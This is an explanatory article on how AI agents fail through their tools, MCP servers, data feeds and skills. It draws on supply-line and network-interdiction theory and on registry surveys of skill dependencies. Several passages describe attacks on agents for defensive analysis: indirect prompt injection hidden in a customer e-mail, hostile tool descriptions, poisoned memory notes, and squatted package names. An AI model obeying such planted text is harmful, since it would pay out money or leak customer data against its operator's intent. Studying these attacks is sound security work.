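# How AI agents fail through the tools, APIs and data feeds they depend on

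## What an AI agent depends on and how a dependency fails

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or gives up. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and move money. In each job, the agent relies on programs and data that are outside the model and often belong to someone else.

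A dependency is anything outside an agent that the agent needs to finish a task correctly. Agents also have transitive dependencies, which they rely on only because another dependency does. For example, a payment tool may need a currency library that the agent's operator has never heard of. Any dependency can break or change, and whoever controls one gains some influence over every agent that uses it. An agent needs data and services for as long as it works, so its dependencies are more like an army's supply line than the parts list of a finished machine, though how far the resemblance goes is an open question.

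### The agent loop

A retailer in Singapore might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent has four tools, which read the customer-service inbox, query the order database, fetch exchange rates and issue payments. A customer in the United States writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund in US dollars.

1. The retailer's program sends the model a block of text, called the context, which contains the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool and the task.
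2. The model answers with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Here it asks for the newest e-mail.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and makes its next request, perhaps a database query with the order number from the e-mail.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program stops it.

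Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this division of labour as a contract. The model can only request an action, which other code then carries out. The model does not see the tool's code, so it must judge the tool by the description of its inputs and the result it returns.

The result can contain very little information. In an example from the newsletter post *Tool Use 101*, an exchange-rate lookup returns only the text "1 USD = 1.34 SGD", with no timestamp or source. Suppose the refund agent receives that text and the order database shows a price of 134 Singapore dollars. The model divides 134 by 1.34, requests a payment of 100 US dollars and closes the case.

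Some tools run on the model provider's machines instead of the operator's. When an agent uses Anthropic's web search tool, for example, Anthropic normally runs the search and gives the results to the model before the operator's program receives anything, so the operator cannot inspect them first.

### What the refund agent depends on

Four tools sounds like a short list of dependencies, but each tool brings others with it, and so does the model.

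| Dependency | Its part in the refund agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Runs the language model that chooses each step | An AI company |
| Gateway or router | Passes requests to one of several model providers | The retailer (gateway) or a third party (router) |
| Software package | Supplies code for the loop, the e-mail reader and the database connection | Outside maintainers, often volunteers |
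| MCP server | Offers the order-database and payment tools | The retailer or the payment company |
| Skill | Explains how to handle a disputed refund | Whoever wrote and published it |
| Retrieved document | The customer's e-mail; the returns policy | The customer; the policy's author |
| Data feed | Supplies the exchange rate | A data vendor |
| Credential | Unlocks the database and the payment account | The service that issued it |

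A gateway and a router both hold the API keys for several model providers and forward the agent's requests to them. The agent's operator usually runs the gateway, but a router belongs to a third party, which handles every prompt and reply. A data feed is a source of regularly updated values that an agent reads and acts on.

A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. For example, the skill *MCP best practices* gives advice on programming tool servers, including the default value of each setting. Developers and agents find skills in a registry, a public catalogue from which they also install tools and software packages.

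Agents differ from ordinary software largely in when their dependencies are chosen. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, gives the example of a program that imports the numerical library numpy. The program resolves that name to one specific file before deployment, so engineers can check the file in advance. An agent chooses much of what it needs while it works, based on what seems relevant. In the survey's example, a travel agent searches for a hotel in Berlin, reads a blog post that promises a corporate discount, and downloads a Python library that the post suggests. Nobody could have listed that library when they approved the agent. The refund agent is less exposed because the retailer fixes its four tools beforehand, but every e-mail it opens is still new material that no one has vetted.

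*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) adds prompt templates and tool descriptions to the list of dependencies, because a change in their wording can change what an agent does even when the code and version number stay the same. The paper also warns that an operator may check every component and still run something different moments later, because a package has updated itself or a model's address now leads to a different model.

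### How text from a tool becomes an instruction

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to agents through this standard. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how agents use these servers. The agent's application connects to each server and requests a list of tools. Each server returns every tool's name, description and schema of expected inputs. The application merges the lists into one catalogue for the model. When the model requests a tool, the application sends the call to the right server and adds the reply to the conversation.

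Text from a server therefore enters the model's context twice, first as a tool's description and later as the tool's result. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, from the tool definitions and the operator's own text. The published template puts the tool definitions first. Anthropic also calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, so whoever writes a description can influence what the model does.

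The results an agent receives can also steer it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, traces this weakness to how language models work. Programmers can make a database engine keep commands separate from stored values, but a language model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions. Developers can train a model to prefer the operator's instructions, or mark other text as data, but the underlying technology still makes no such distinction.

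Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, in which they place instructions in material the agent will read so that it treats data as commands. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and described several routes, including web pages that a search retrieves and e-mails that an assistant processes. In the refund case, the customer could include a line in white type telling the agent to refund twenty other orders to her card. She would only need to send the message, with no password or access to the retailer's systems.

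*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) makes the usual distinction between a trusted prompt, which the system's designer writes, and untrusted data, such as retrieved documents and tool results. Tool descriptions don't fit this distinction well, because a third party may have written them, yet the agent receives them with the operator's instructions as part of the trusted prompt.

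The danger also depends on which tools an agent has in combination. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol, writing on the project's blog (2026), cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The refund agent has all three if we count payments as outside communication, since a payment's reference field can carry text to a stranger's account. No single tool creates the problem, so a review of each server on its own could miss it.

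### Five ways for a dependency to fail

A dependency can be absent, wrong, changed, hostile or withdrawn. These categories overlap, but they call for different responses, and some failures are easier to notice than others.

An absent dependency does not respond. For example, if the exchange-rate service times out, the agent cannot calculate the refund. This failure is normally loud, meaning that it produces an error message or a timeout. The Model Context Protocol specification has a flag that marks a result as an error so that the model can correct its request or try again.

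An agent can safely retry an exchange-rate lookup, but retrying a payment is risky. If the payment tool receives the request but doesn't respond, the agent cannot tell whether the customer has been paid, and a second attempt may pay her twice. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) therefore separates uncertain execution from definite failure. An MCP server can declare that a tool is safe to call twice with the same arguments, and without that declaration a client should assume it is not. But the declaration is only a hint. The US National Security Agency warned in guidance published in May 2026 that safe repetition "is not directly enforced by MCP" (quoted in TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*).

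A wrong dependency returns false data. If the feed supplies a stale rate of 1.28, the customer receives 104.69 US dollars instead of 100. If the feed inverts the rate and returns 0.746, she receives about 180. Both are silent failures because the rates are well-formed numbers in the right place, so they pass a format check and the agent has no error to react to. An operator who watches only for error messages would think the system was healthy. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) lists stale retrieval and reduced access to data among the faults that let an agent keep producing outputs after it has become unreliable.

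Engineers call it drift when a tool's interface or behaviour changes after agents have come to rely on it. If the payment company switched its amounts from dollars to cents, a refund of 100 would pay out one dollar without an error. A renamed field would at least produce an error. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in agent software, warns that even minor changes to an interface can disrupt the agents that use it.

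The model itself and the protocol that connects it to tools can also change. Several recent Claude models reject requests that force the model to use a particular tool, so a retailer whose program relies on forcing would get errors after upgrading to one of them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions from the protocol. Servers that must remember something between calls now give the model an explicit identifier to include in later calls. MCP lets servers announce changes to their tools, but only to clients that have asked for the notices, and it doesn't guarantee delivery. An agent can therefore work for a while from an outdated list of tools.

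A dependency is hostile when someone intends it to cause harm. The operator of a payment server might write a tool description that instructs the model to include the customer's address and order history in every call, or might label a tool read-only when it can delete records. A hostile dependency can also imitate any of the other failures, for instance by returning a false exchange rate only when the refund is large. This makes it hard to tell malice from a bug by looking at a single result.

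Withdrawal means that the owner ends the service, or ends it for this customer. The data vendor closes its free tier, the model provider retires the model, or the payment company revokes the agent's credential. Waiting will not help, so the retailer has to find a substitute, and it has more time to do so if the owner gives notice. Deprecated features remain in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification for at least twelve months, while a revoked credential stops working at once. Substitution may be slow even with notice. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* cites a finding by European banking supervisors that 82% of the critical functions banks outsource externally are difficult or impossible to substitute. That figure covers banks' suppliers in general, and agents may be easier or harder to move to a new supplier.

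### An operator's failure and an attacker's leverage

The retailer wants to know whether the right customer received the right sum, so it sees both an outage and a theft as failed refunds. The dependencies that matter most to it are the ones the task requires. An attacker instead looks for a component that many agents share and that can make them act.

The two rankings can differ a good deal. The retailer can't operate without its order database, but an attacker who takes it over reaches only one agent. The exchange-rate feed is minor, and staff could replace it in an afternoon, but if a thousand shops read the same feed, one false rate affects transactions at all of them. Public text can also reach many agents. Greshake and colleagues argued that instructions in content that applications retrieve could affect millions of users.

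*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), another survey of attacks on agents, describes several positions an attacker can work from. A malicious content provider controls a page or document that the agent reads, a supply-chain attacker tampers with a package or plugin, and a third attacker takes over a service that the agent already trusts, such as an e-mail account. Yang and colleagues use the term "runtime supplier" for an attacker who plants harmful material in an agent's surroundings for the agent to fetch.

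### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use theory to identify which failures are possible and where one component would affect many agents, but not how often these failures happen. Surveys of registries count the available tools and record what they require, but they don't measure how many working agents load a given tool. Thousands of people may download a package that few of them use. Each survey also covers a single moment, so researchers have to return to the same tools over months to measure drift.

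Experiments can establish cause. A researcher who feeds an agent a false exchange rate, and changes nothing else, learns what that fault does to that agent. But because the researcher chose the fault, the experiment does not show how often it occurs in real use. Field measurements of live services are closer to real use, but the researcher gives up control over what those services do.

Incident reports show that a failure has happened outside the laboratory, and sometimes how much harm it did. They come from organisations that noticed a problem and chose to disclose it, so they probably under-represent silent failures. For example, a retailer that pays refunds at an out-of-date exchange rate won't know there is a problem to report until someone checks the accounts.

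## What theories of supply lines and networks predict

An agent's dependencies form a network, and researchers in other fields have long studied what happens when part of a network stops working. Military historians have described armies that ran short of food and fuel, and mathematicians have worked out which railway links a bomber should hit. Their conclusions apply to AI agents only by analogy, but the analogy yields predictions specific enough to test.

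### Armies that forage and armies with supply lines

A supply line is the flow of goods that an active force consumes. Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977) is a history of how European armies were fed and armed from the seventeenth century to the Second World War. For most of that period, armies mainly consumed food and fodder, and they took much of it from the land they marched through. An army that stood still soon emptied the surrounding farms, so it had to keep moving. By the First World War, armies were using huge amounts of ammunition, which they couldn't gather from the countryside. They depended on railways and depots, and an army that moved quickly was harder to supply than one that stayed put.

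Agents can get what they need through a supply line or by foraging. The refund agent has a supply line, because the retailer chose its four tools in advance and the agent stops if any of them stops working. The travel agent was foraging when it searched for a hotel and downloaded a library from a blog. It is harder to cut off because it can look elsewhere, but it has less protection against bad supplies.

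### Maximum flow and minimum cut

The mathematics of cutting a supply line dates from the Cold War. In *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, Harris and Ross (1955) estimated how much freight the Soviet Union could send by rail into Eastern Europe. They wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted to know what air attacks on the railways would achieve. The report stayed secret until 1999, when the Pentagon released it at the request of the mathematician Alexander Schrijver.

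Harris and Ross drew the rail system as a network of points and links. Each point was an operating division, the district that one railway office managed, and each link had a capacity in tons a day. Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, counts 44 points and 105 links. Harris and Ross found a traffic plan that delivered 163,000 tons a day. They also drew a line labelled "the bottleneck" across the map. The links that crossed it had a combined capacity of 163,000 tons a day.

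In a freight network, a cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from origin to destination, with every link in the set needed to block the way. All the freight has to cross the cut somewhere, so no plan can deliver more than the cut's links can carry. If a plan delivers exactly that much, no other plan can deliver more and no other cut can have a smaller capacity. Ford and Fulkerson, who learned of the problem from Harris, proved in *Maximal Flow Through a Network* that the largest possible flow in any such network equals the total capacity of the smallest cut, known as the minimum cut.

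Adding capacity outside the minimum cut therefore does not increase the total flow. In the plan that Harris and Ross found, trains used only about 58% of the capacity in western Russia, and more track there would not have increased deliveries. Similarly, suppose an agent reaches three data vendors through one gateway. If each vendor accepts 600 requests a minute and the gateway can handle 1,000, adding a fourth vendor does not raise the agent's limit above 1,000.

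Harris and Ross also criticised the usual practice of treating a rail network as a set of separate through lines, because traffic might still get through by other routes even if an enemy cut every one of those lines. In their example, two towns exchange 40 trains a day, 30 directly and 10 through a third town. If the direct line were cut, they guessed that the detour could carry 15 to 18 trains a day instead of 10, since the terminals in both towns can handle 40. They based this guess on a railway specialist's sense of how staff adapt, which capacity tables don't include.

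### How an attacker chooses what to cut

Interdiction means cutting or degrading a network at chosen points to reduce what gets through. An attacker with limited resources has to choose which links to cut. Wollmer (1964), in *Removing Arcs from a Network*, asked which *n* links to remove to reduce the maximum flow most. He had road repairs and traffic accidents in mind rather than an enemy, and his method worked only for certain networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without links crossing.

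Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) added an opponent with limited resources. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, give the problem in a form that comes to this:

z\*(R) = min over x [ max over y (total flow from source to destination) ]

subject to:

- Σ rₖxₖ ≤ R, where each xₖ is 0 or 1
- 0 ≤ yₖ ≤ uₖ(1 − xₖ) for every link k
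- at every point between source and destination, inflow equals outflow

Here uₖ is the capacity of link k, yₖ is the flow along it and rₖ is the amount of resources needed to destroy it. The attacker sets xₖ to 1 to destroy the link, which reduces its capacity to zero, and can use at most R resources in total. The inner part of the formula is the most that the network's user can send over the links that survive a given attack. In the outer part, the attacker anticipates the user's response and picks the attack that makes this amount as small as possible.

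Royset and Wood show that the attacker can solve the same problem by choosing one cut and using the whole budget on links in it. Damage scattered across the map is mostly wasted, because traffic goes around it. But finding the best cut is hard. Wood proved the problem strongly NP-complete even when every link takes the same effort to destroy, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Stopping all flow with the least effort is much easier, since it only requires finding a minimum cut, with the effort needed to destroy each link in place of its capacity.

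Cormican (1995), in a thesis that Wood co-supervised, lists reducing drug imports and planning air attacks on enemy supply lines among the model's uses. In later models, the side under attack can do more. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) models terrorists and a government acting in turn. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) uses a similar game to plan a network's defences before an attack.

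Two assumptions fit agents poorly. Brown and colleagues assume that each side can see what the other has, but an attacker may not know which vendors an agent uses. Wood's formula assumes that the user reroutes perfectly after the attack. A retailer that never set up a second vendor can't reroute, so the formula may understate the harm from any given attack.

### Three exchange-rate vendors behind one gateway

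Suppose the retailer buys exchange rates from vendors A, B and C. The refund agent reaches all three through one gateway, which holds the retailer's keys for them. A and B resell rates from the same bank, while C has its own source. The agent can finish a refund if any one vendor answers.

Disabling the gateway alone leaves the agent without a rate, because every request passes through it. If the agent calls the three vendors directly, someone must disable at least two components: the bank, which both A and B depend on, and either C or its source.

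A larger cut can take less effort than the smallest one. Suppose an attacker needs 5 units of effort to disable the gateway, 3 to disable a vendor and 2 to disable a source. An attacker with only 4 units can't disable the gateway but can disable both sources, which leaves the agent with no rates. A retailer that spent its whole security budget on the gateway would still be exposed to this attack.

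An attacker who wants to falsify the rate must compromise a different number of sources. Suppose the agent asks all three vendors and uses the median (the middle value), so that one outlying answer does no harm.

| Arrangement | Components to disable to stop all rates | Components to control to falsify the median |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors behind one gateway | 1 | 1 |
| Direct calls, A and B share a source | 2 | 1 |
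| Direct calls, three separate sources | 3 | 2 |

Whoever controls the bank can make A and B report the same false rate, and the median will then be false even though C is right. Removing the gateway makes an outage less likely but leaves the agent just as exposed to a single corrupt source. To fix that, the retailer has to replace A or B with a vendor that gets its rates elsewhere. The retailer would first need to know that A and B share a source, which the vendors may not disclose.

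### Shared causes and powerful hubs

*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001), by Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly, distinguishes four ways in which networks such as power, water and telecommunications depend on one another. A dependence is physical if one network needs material goods from another, such as coal for a power station, and cyber if it needs information. Two facilities are geographically linked if one local event, such as a flood, can damage both. Any other link, such as one through prices or laws, is logical.

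They also distinguish three patterns of failure. In a cascading failure, one network's breakdown causes another's, as when a cloud outage takes down a payment service. In an escalating failure, one breakdown makes a separate one worse, as when the retailer's staff take longer to fix the payment tool because their chat system is down. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent components fail for one shared reason, such as an outage at the bank that supplies both A and B.

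The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that states with legal authority over a hub can use it as a weapon. They describe a "panopticon effect", in which the state collects information that passes through the hub, and a "chokepoint effect", in which it denies others access. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure from the United States and Europe.

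The operator of a third-party router between agents and model providers has both powers on a smaller scale. It can read every prompt and refuse any customer, and a government with authority over it might compel it to do either. The operator can also rewrite a reply before the agent reads it, which goes beyond the two effects Farrell and Newman describe. This may matter more for an agent that acts on replies without a person checking them.

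### Twenty calls in a row

Networks can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a task needs twenty tool calls, each of which works 99% of the time, and the task fails if any call fails. If the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty calls succeed is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, so nearly one task in five fails even though every tool looks reliable on its own.

The 81.8% figure assumes that the twenty calls fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If they all go to one service that is down 1% of the time, for hours at a stretch, they will usually succeed or fail together, and the task will succeed about 99% of the time. The figure fits an agent that calls many unrelated services, or one that calls a single service whose errors come at random.

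If each call has a backup that also works 99% of the time, and the two fail independently, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in 10,000. The chance of completing all twenty calls then rises to 0.9999²⁰, or about 99.8%.

Real backups often share something with the service they replace. Suppose that 10% of failures have a common cause that disables both services at once. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, with beta equal to 0.1. For each call:

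- the common cause strikes with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- each service also fails alone with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so both do so with probability 0.009² = 0.000081
- the call therefore fails with a probability of about 0.00108

Over twenty calls the success rate is about 97.9%, so roughly 21 in a thousand tasks fail, compared with 2 if the backups are independent and 182 with no backups. The backups are still well worth having, but the common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the remaining failures. More backups of the same kind would barely help, because even an unlimited number could not raise the success rate above 0.999²⁰, or 98.0%.

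The calculation also assumes that the agent notices each failure and switches to the backup, which it won't do after a silent failure. If half of each service's failures were silent and the backups were fully independent, a call would fail with a probability of about 0.00505, and the task would succeed only 90.4% of the time. In this example, silent failures reduce the success rate more than the common cause did.

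### A supply line or a software supply chain

Software engineers usually speak of a supply chain, meaning the series of people and companies behind a finished product. A program's supply chain includes the people who wrote its libraries and the companies that built and distributed them.

Engineers can check this chain before the program runs, but not the dependencies that an agent picks up while it works. Yang and colleagues also note that the dependencies of ordinary software form a graph without loops, in which a program relies on a library and the library relies on others, whereas an agent's output can come back to it later as input. After misreading a forged e-mail, the refund agent might write in a customer's file that she "is entitled to refunds without a receipt". The next month, it might read the note as an established fact and approve another refund. In the worst case that Yang and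 colleagues describe, text written by an attacker spreads from agent to agent in this way even though the code has no flaw.

The flow model also has trouble with loops. *Maximal Flow Through a Network* leaves out trains that travel around a circuit, because they contribute nothing to deliveries. That is reasonable for freight, but loops can matter for agents, because a false note can do more harm each time an agent reads it. Flow models also normally assume that the network stays fixed while the analyst looks for a cut, whereas an agent searching for tools or data adds new links during a task.

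The idea of a supply line better fits the timing of an agent's inputs. The refund agent needs a fresh exchange rate each day, and nobody can inspect tomorrow's rate in advance. But agents have a supply chain as well. A flaw in the package that connects the refund agent to its database is a supply-chain problem in the ordinary sense. An operator needs the idea of a supply chain for what it can check before the agent starts, and the idea of a supply line for what arrives afterwards.

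In his essay *I Am Not a Supplier* (2022), the software developer Thomas Depierre objects to calling volunteers who publish open-source code "suppliers". They have no contract with the companies that use their code, the companies pay them nothing, and the licence offers the code as it is, with no warranty. The volunteers have allowed others to copy their code but have not agreed to deliver anything, as a supplier would. Companies that demand security paperwork from them therefore have no right to it.

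Depierre's objection is strong against any plan that relies on maintainers to meet a company's standards, but weaker against the network models, in which a link can fail whether or not anyone promised to maintain it. Volunteer maintainers are closer to the farmers in van Creveld's account, who fed foraging armies without ever having agreed to supply them. An operator that depends on volunteers can pay the maintainer, take over the work or keep its own copy of the code, but it has no contract to enforce.

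### Four predictions

If agents do resemble forces at the end of a supply line, four things should follow.

1. Concentration: a few shared components should account for a large part of the total harm, because many agents' minimum cuts run through them. If agents routinely carried on through the loss of a widely used gateway or model provider, the prediction would be wrong.

2. Redundancy: backups should help only to the extent that they fail separately. An operator with two vendors that use different sources should have fewer failed tasks than one with four vendors that share a source. Backups should also help much more with outages than with false data, since an agent switches only when it notices a fault.

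3. Stockpiles: stored copies should carry an agent through an interruption for as long as the stored item stays good. Harris and Ross admitted that their method did not yet handle storage realistically, and Brown and colleagues later took the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve as one of their examples. Oil keeps for years and a software package may work for months, but an exchange rate can be out of date within minutes. Pinning, which fixes a dependency to one exact version or file fingerprint, should protect an agent from unwanted changes. It will not help if the owner deletes the file, unless the operator has kept a copy. For fast-moving data, a stockpile may even turn a loud failure into a silent one, because the agent goes on working with an old value.

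4. Substitution: the harm from losing a dependency should depend less on its importance than on how long it takes to replace. Operators that have already tested an alternative should recover soonest. They may also overload it. Waller (2026), in *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility*, an opinion column on army logistics, describes a convoy that takes a safer but longer route. The waiting unit runs low on ammunition and sends a second request, which takes resources from another mission. Agents that retry a failed call, or all switch to the same second vendor, could cause similar trouble. If so, outages at large providers should be followed by slowdowns at their main competitors.

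Researchers can test parts of the first and last predictions against incident reports. The second and third are easier to test by experiment, because researchers can choose which faults the backups share and how old the stored data is.

### What logistics may miss

Unlike fuel delivered to a tank, text delivered to an agent can redirect it, because the model reads data and instructions in the same stream. Wood's attacker tries to reduce the flow, but an attacker who plants instructions wants the flow to continue. This attacker would keep the gateway running and alter one reply in a thousand, so the network would look healthy to anyone measuring only how much gets through. The idea of a cut might still be useful if analysts asked which components can change a message instead of which can stop one, as in the right-hand column of the table above. But they would also need to measure what a message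 can make an agent do, and flow models don't provide a way to do that.

Supply lines also carry traffic back to the supplier. In the traffic plans that Harris and Ross drew up, an equal number of trains returned eastward to keep the rolling stock in balance. An agent likewise sends its suppliers customer records, prompts and often the credentials that unlock its accounts. Yang and colleagues note that operators frequently give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that the agents can finish their tasks. A vendor that delivers little of value could therefore still be dangerous because of what it receives. A map of an agent's dependencies would need to show both directions, and the two might have quite different minimum cuts.

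Finally, an army's quartermasters decide where its supplies come from, while some agents choose their own suppliers by comparing a written request with written descriptions of the available tools. Yang and colleagues describe attackers who word a tool's description to match common requests, so that the agent picks it over a legitimate tool. Agents also sometimes invent the name of a software package that doesn't exist, and if an attacker has already registered that name, the agent may install the attacker's package. This makes substitution risky, because when an attacker disables a trusted tool, the agent may look for a replacement and find the one the attacker has prepared. Rerouting always helps the defender in Wood's model, but here the attacker may be relying on it.

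## Registry surveys: what tools and skills depend on

Finding the weak points of a network requires a map of it. Software engineers already map the dependencies of ordinary programs, but their methods cover only part of what an agent depends on. Researchers have extended these methods and applied them to public registries, which now list more than a million skills and over 100,000 MCP servers.

### What a software bill of materials leaves out

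A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins. A software bill of materials (SBOM) names each package in a program, its version and the other packages it depends on. Two standards for SBOMs are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the OWASP Foundation. If someone finds a flaw in a library, a company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains that library.

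Engineers usually produce SBOMs with generators. These programs read manifests, in which developers declare the packages they need, and lockfiles, which record the exact version of each package. Skills have no standard place to declare dependencies. A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a short block of metadata followed by instructions in ordinary language. An author might write "extract the total with the PDF package, then follow the refund-policy skill". That sentence creates two dependencies, but a generator that looks for a manifest will find neither. SPDX and CycloneDX also don't include skills as a component type, so an SBOM has no proper way to record that one skill relies on another.

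*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 30% of skills had dependencies, but only 1.4% of public skills had metadata fields that could hold them.

### How SkillDepAnalyzer maps a skill

Jia and colleagues wrote a program, SkillDepAnalyzer, that finds dependencies in prose as well as in code. It works in five steps.

1. It extracts clues. The program reads the skill's name, version and description from the metadata, then searches the whole skill for signs of a dependency, such as an installation command or the name of another skill.
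2. It grades the evidence. An installation command is strong evidence that a skill needs a package. A package name in a sentence is weak evidence, because the author may have mentioned it only as an example. For weak clues, the program looks for an exact match in the package registry and checks whether the surrounding text implies a real need. It keeps doubtful clues as notes and leaves them out of the map.
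3. It sorts the confirmed dependencies into skills, packages and external services, such as MCP servers. Since many skills share a name, it also compares their repositories and file paths.
4. It resolves dependencies recursively. The program looks up what each package needs and repeats the whole analysis on each skill it has found. It keeps a list of the skills it has visited, so two skills that refer to each other don't trap it in a loop.
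5. It writes a SkillBOM, a bill of materials with entries for skills and for the use of services. Other software can convert a SkillBOM to and from the older SBOM standards.

The recursion stops at external services because the program cannot inspect a company's servers. A SkillBOM for the refund agent could list exchange-rate vendors A and B, but it would not show that both get their rates from the same bank.

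To test SkillDepAnalyzer, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills. They disagreed on only 11 of nearly 1,600 dependencies. SkillDepAnalyzer found 98% of them, and 92% of those it reported were correct. The best of five SBOM generators, Microsoft's sbom-tool, found 56% of the packages and none of the skills or services. A DeepSeek language model with a fixed prompt found 55% of all dependencies, and fewer than half of those it reported were correct. On another 100 skills with longer dependency chains, SkillDepAnalyzer found 93% of the dependencies, and 98% of those it reported were correct.

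The 500 skills had about three dependencies each, because the researchers chose them to include every kind of evidence. Across the whole registry, nearly two-thirds of skills have no dependencies that the program can detect. The error rate could be higher across the registry, because any dependency the program reports for a skill that has none is a false alarm.

### Dependencies in 1.43 million skills

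Jia and colleagues then ran the program on SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skills on the code-hosting site GitHub. The registry listed 1.64 million skills on June 6, 2026, of which they could download 1.43 million.

| Direct dependency | Share of skills that have it |
|---|---|
| External service | 22.25% |
| Software package | 15.48% |
| Another skill | 8.92% |
| At least one of these | 36.60% |

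Services are the most common kind of dependency and the kind the program can't inspect. They also best fit the idea of a supply line, because a skill calls a service each time it runs, while a package can be stored on the operator's own disk.

A skill's name often does not identify it uniquely, because 58.73% of skills share a name with at least one other, and nearly all of these differ in content from their namesakes. Only a fifth of skills state a version. An instruction to "follow the refund-policy skill" may therefore lead an agent to any of several different files, and an auditor may have to guess which one it loaded.

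Reuse is also very uneven. The Gini coefficient measures this unevenness. It is 0 when other skills refer to every component equally often and close to 1 when nearly all references go to a few. Adjusted for network size, the coefficient was 0.925 for skills and 0.944 for packages. An earlier study had found 0.87 for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which was already known for heavy concentration. Still, the 20 most popular skills receive only 14% of all references between skills, and the 20 most popular packages receive only about 9% of references to packages. The concentration fits the prediction that many agents share a small number of components, but it does not show that those components cause most of the harm.

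### Why the top skill is not enough

Suppose the retailer installs a skill for disputed refunds. Its dependency graph might look like this:

- **Disputed-refund skill** → receipt-reading skill
- **Receipt-reading skill** → PDF package and parcel-tracking skill
- **PDF package** → image package
- **Parcel-tracking skill** → courier's MCP server

Someone who reads only the disputed-refund skill sees one of its five dependencies. The other four include a server outside the company that may receive customers' addresses. The reader would have to open two more skills to find it.

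Real skills have the same structure. A skill named activator-authoring-cli never mentions the GitHub MCP server, but it can act on GitHub repositories because it relies on another skill, check-updates, that leads to that server. In an extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 names three other skills and no packages, but its full dependency graph contains 1,754 packages.

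Jia and colleagues counted every case in which a skill depends on a package. The skill got the package through another skill in 72% of cases for npm packages and 73% for packages from PyPI, the main Python registry. For example, 1,495 skills directly name rimraf, a package that deletes files, and another 5,160 inherit it. A few skills with enormous dependency graphs may inflate these percentages, because each of their packages counts separately. The typical graph is small, and the median skill has half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. Counting each skill once gives a lower figure, as 22% of skills with any dependency have packages that they get only through other skills.

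Risky services are also easy to miss because skills often reach them only through other skills. Among 1.43 million skills, the researchers found 29 whose dependency graphs included an MCP service with a publicly reported vulnerability or malicious code. Of those, 27 reached the service only through another skill, though a few more cases could change that share considerably. The researchers also looked for skills that could reach services with access to code repositories, browsers, messages or databases. Depending on the category, between 53% and 73% of these skills had such access only through a dependency. These services aren't necessarily faulty, but an operator would want to know about them before giving an agent its credentials.

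Of the skills with dependencies, 30% have at least one loop in their dependency graph, unlike ordinary software. One collection has 140 skills about Bitcoin custody that refer to one another, so an agent that installs one may end up with the rest. An operator who wants to remove a faulty skill from such a group has to check all the others that call it.

### Which flaws an agent can reach

A flaw in a dependency is dangerous only if an attacker can trigger it. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how often that is possible. They studied all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub, a large public registry, in March 2026. They excluded deliberate malware and looked for mistakes by well-meaning authors.

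Two of the four risks studied also occur in ordinary software: packages with known vulnerabilities and unsafe code in a skill's own scripts. The other two arise because a language model reads the skill and its output. SKILL.md may include an instruction to run a risky installation command, or a script may print a password into the agent's context, where a later prompt injection could extract it.

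Software first scanned every skill for these problems. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases from the four main scans by hand, and another checked samples.

| Flaw | Skills the scan flagged | Skills confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Package version with a known vulnerability | 1,555 | 47 in which the agent's input can reach the flaw |
| Script that can run an attacker's text as code or a command | 848 | 315 |
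| Instruction to download a script and run it at once | 727 | 445 |
| Script that prints a credential | 433 | 22 |

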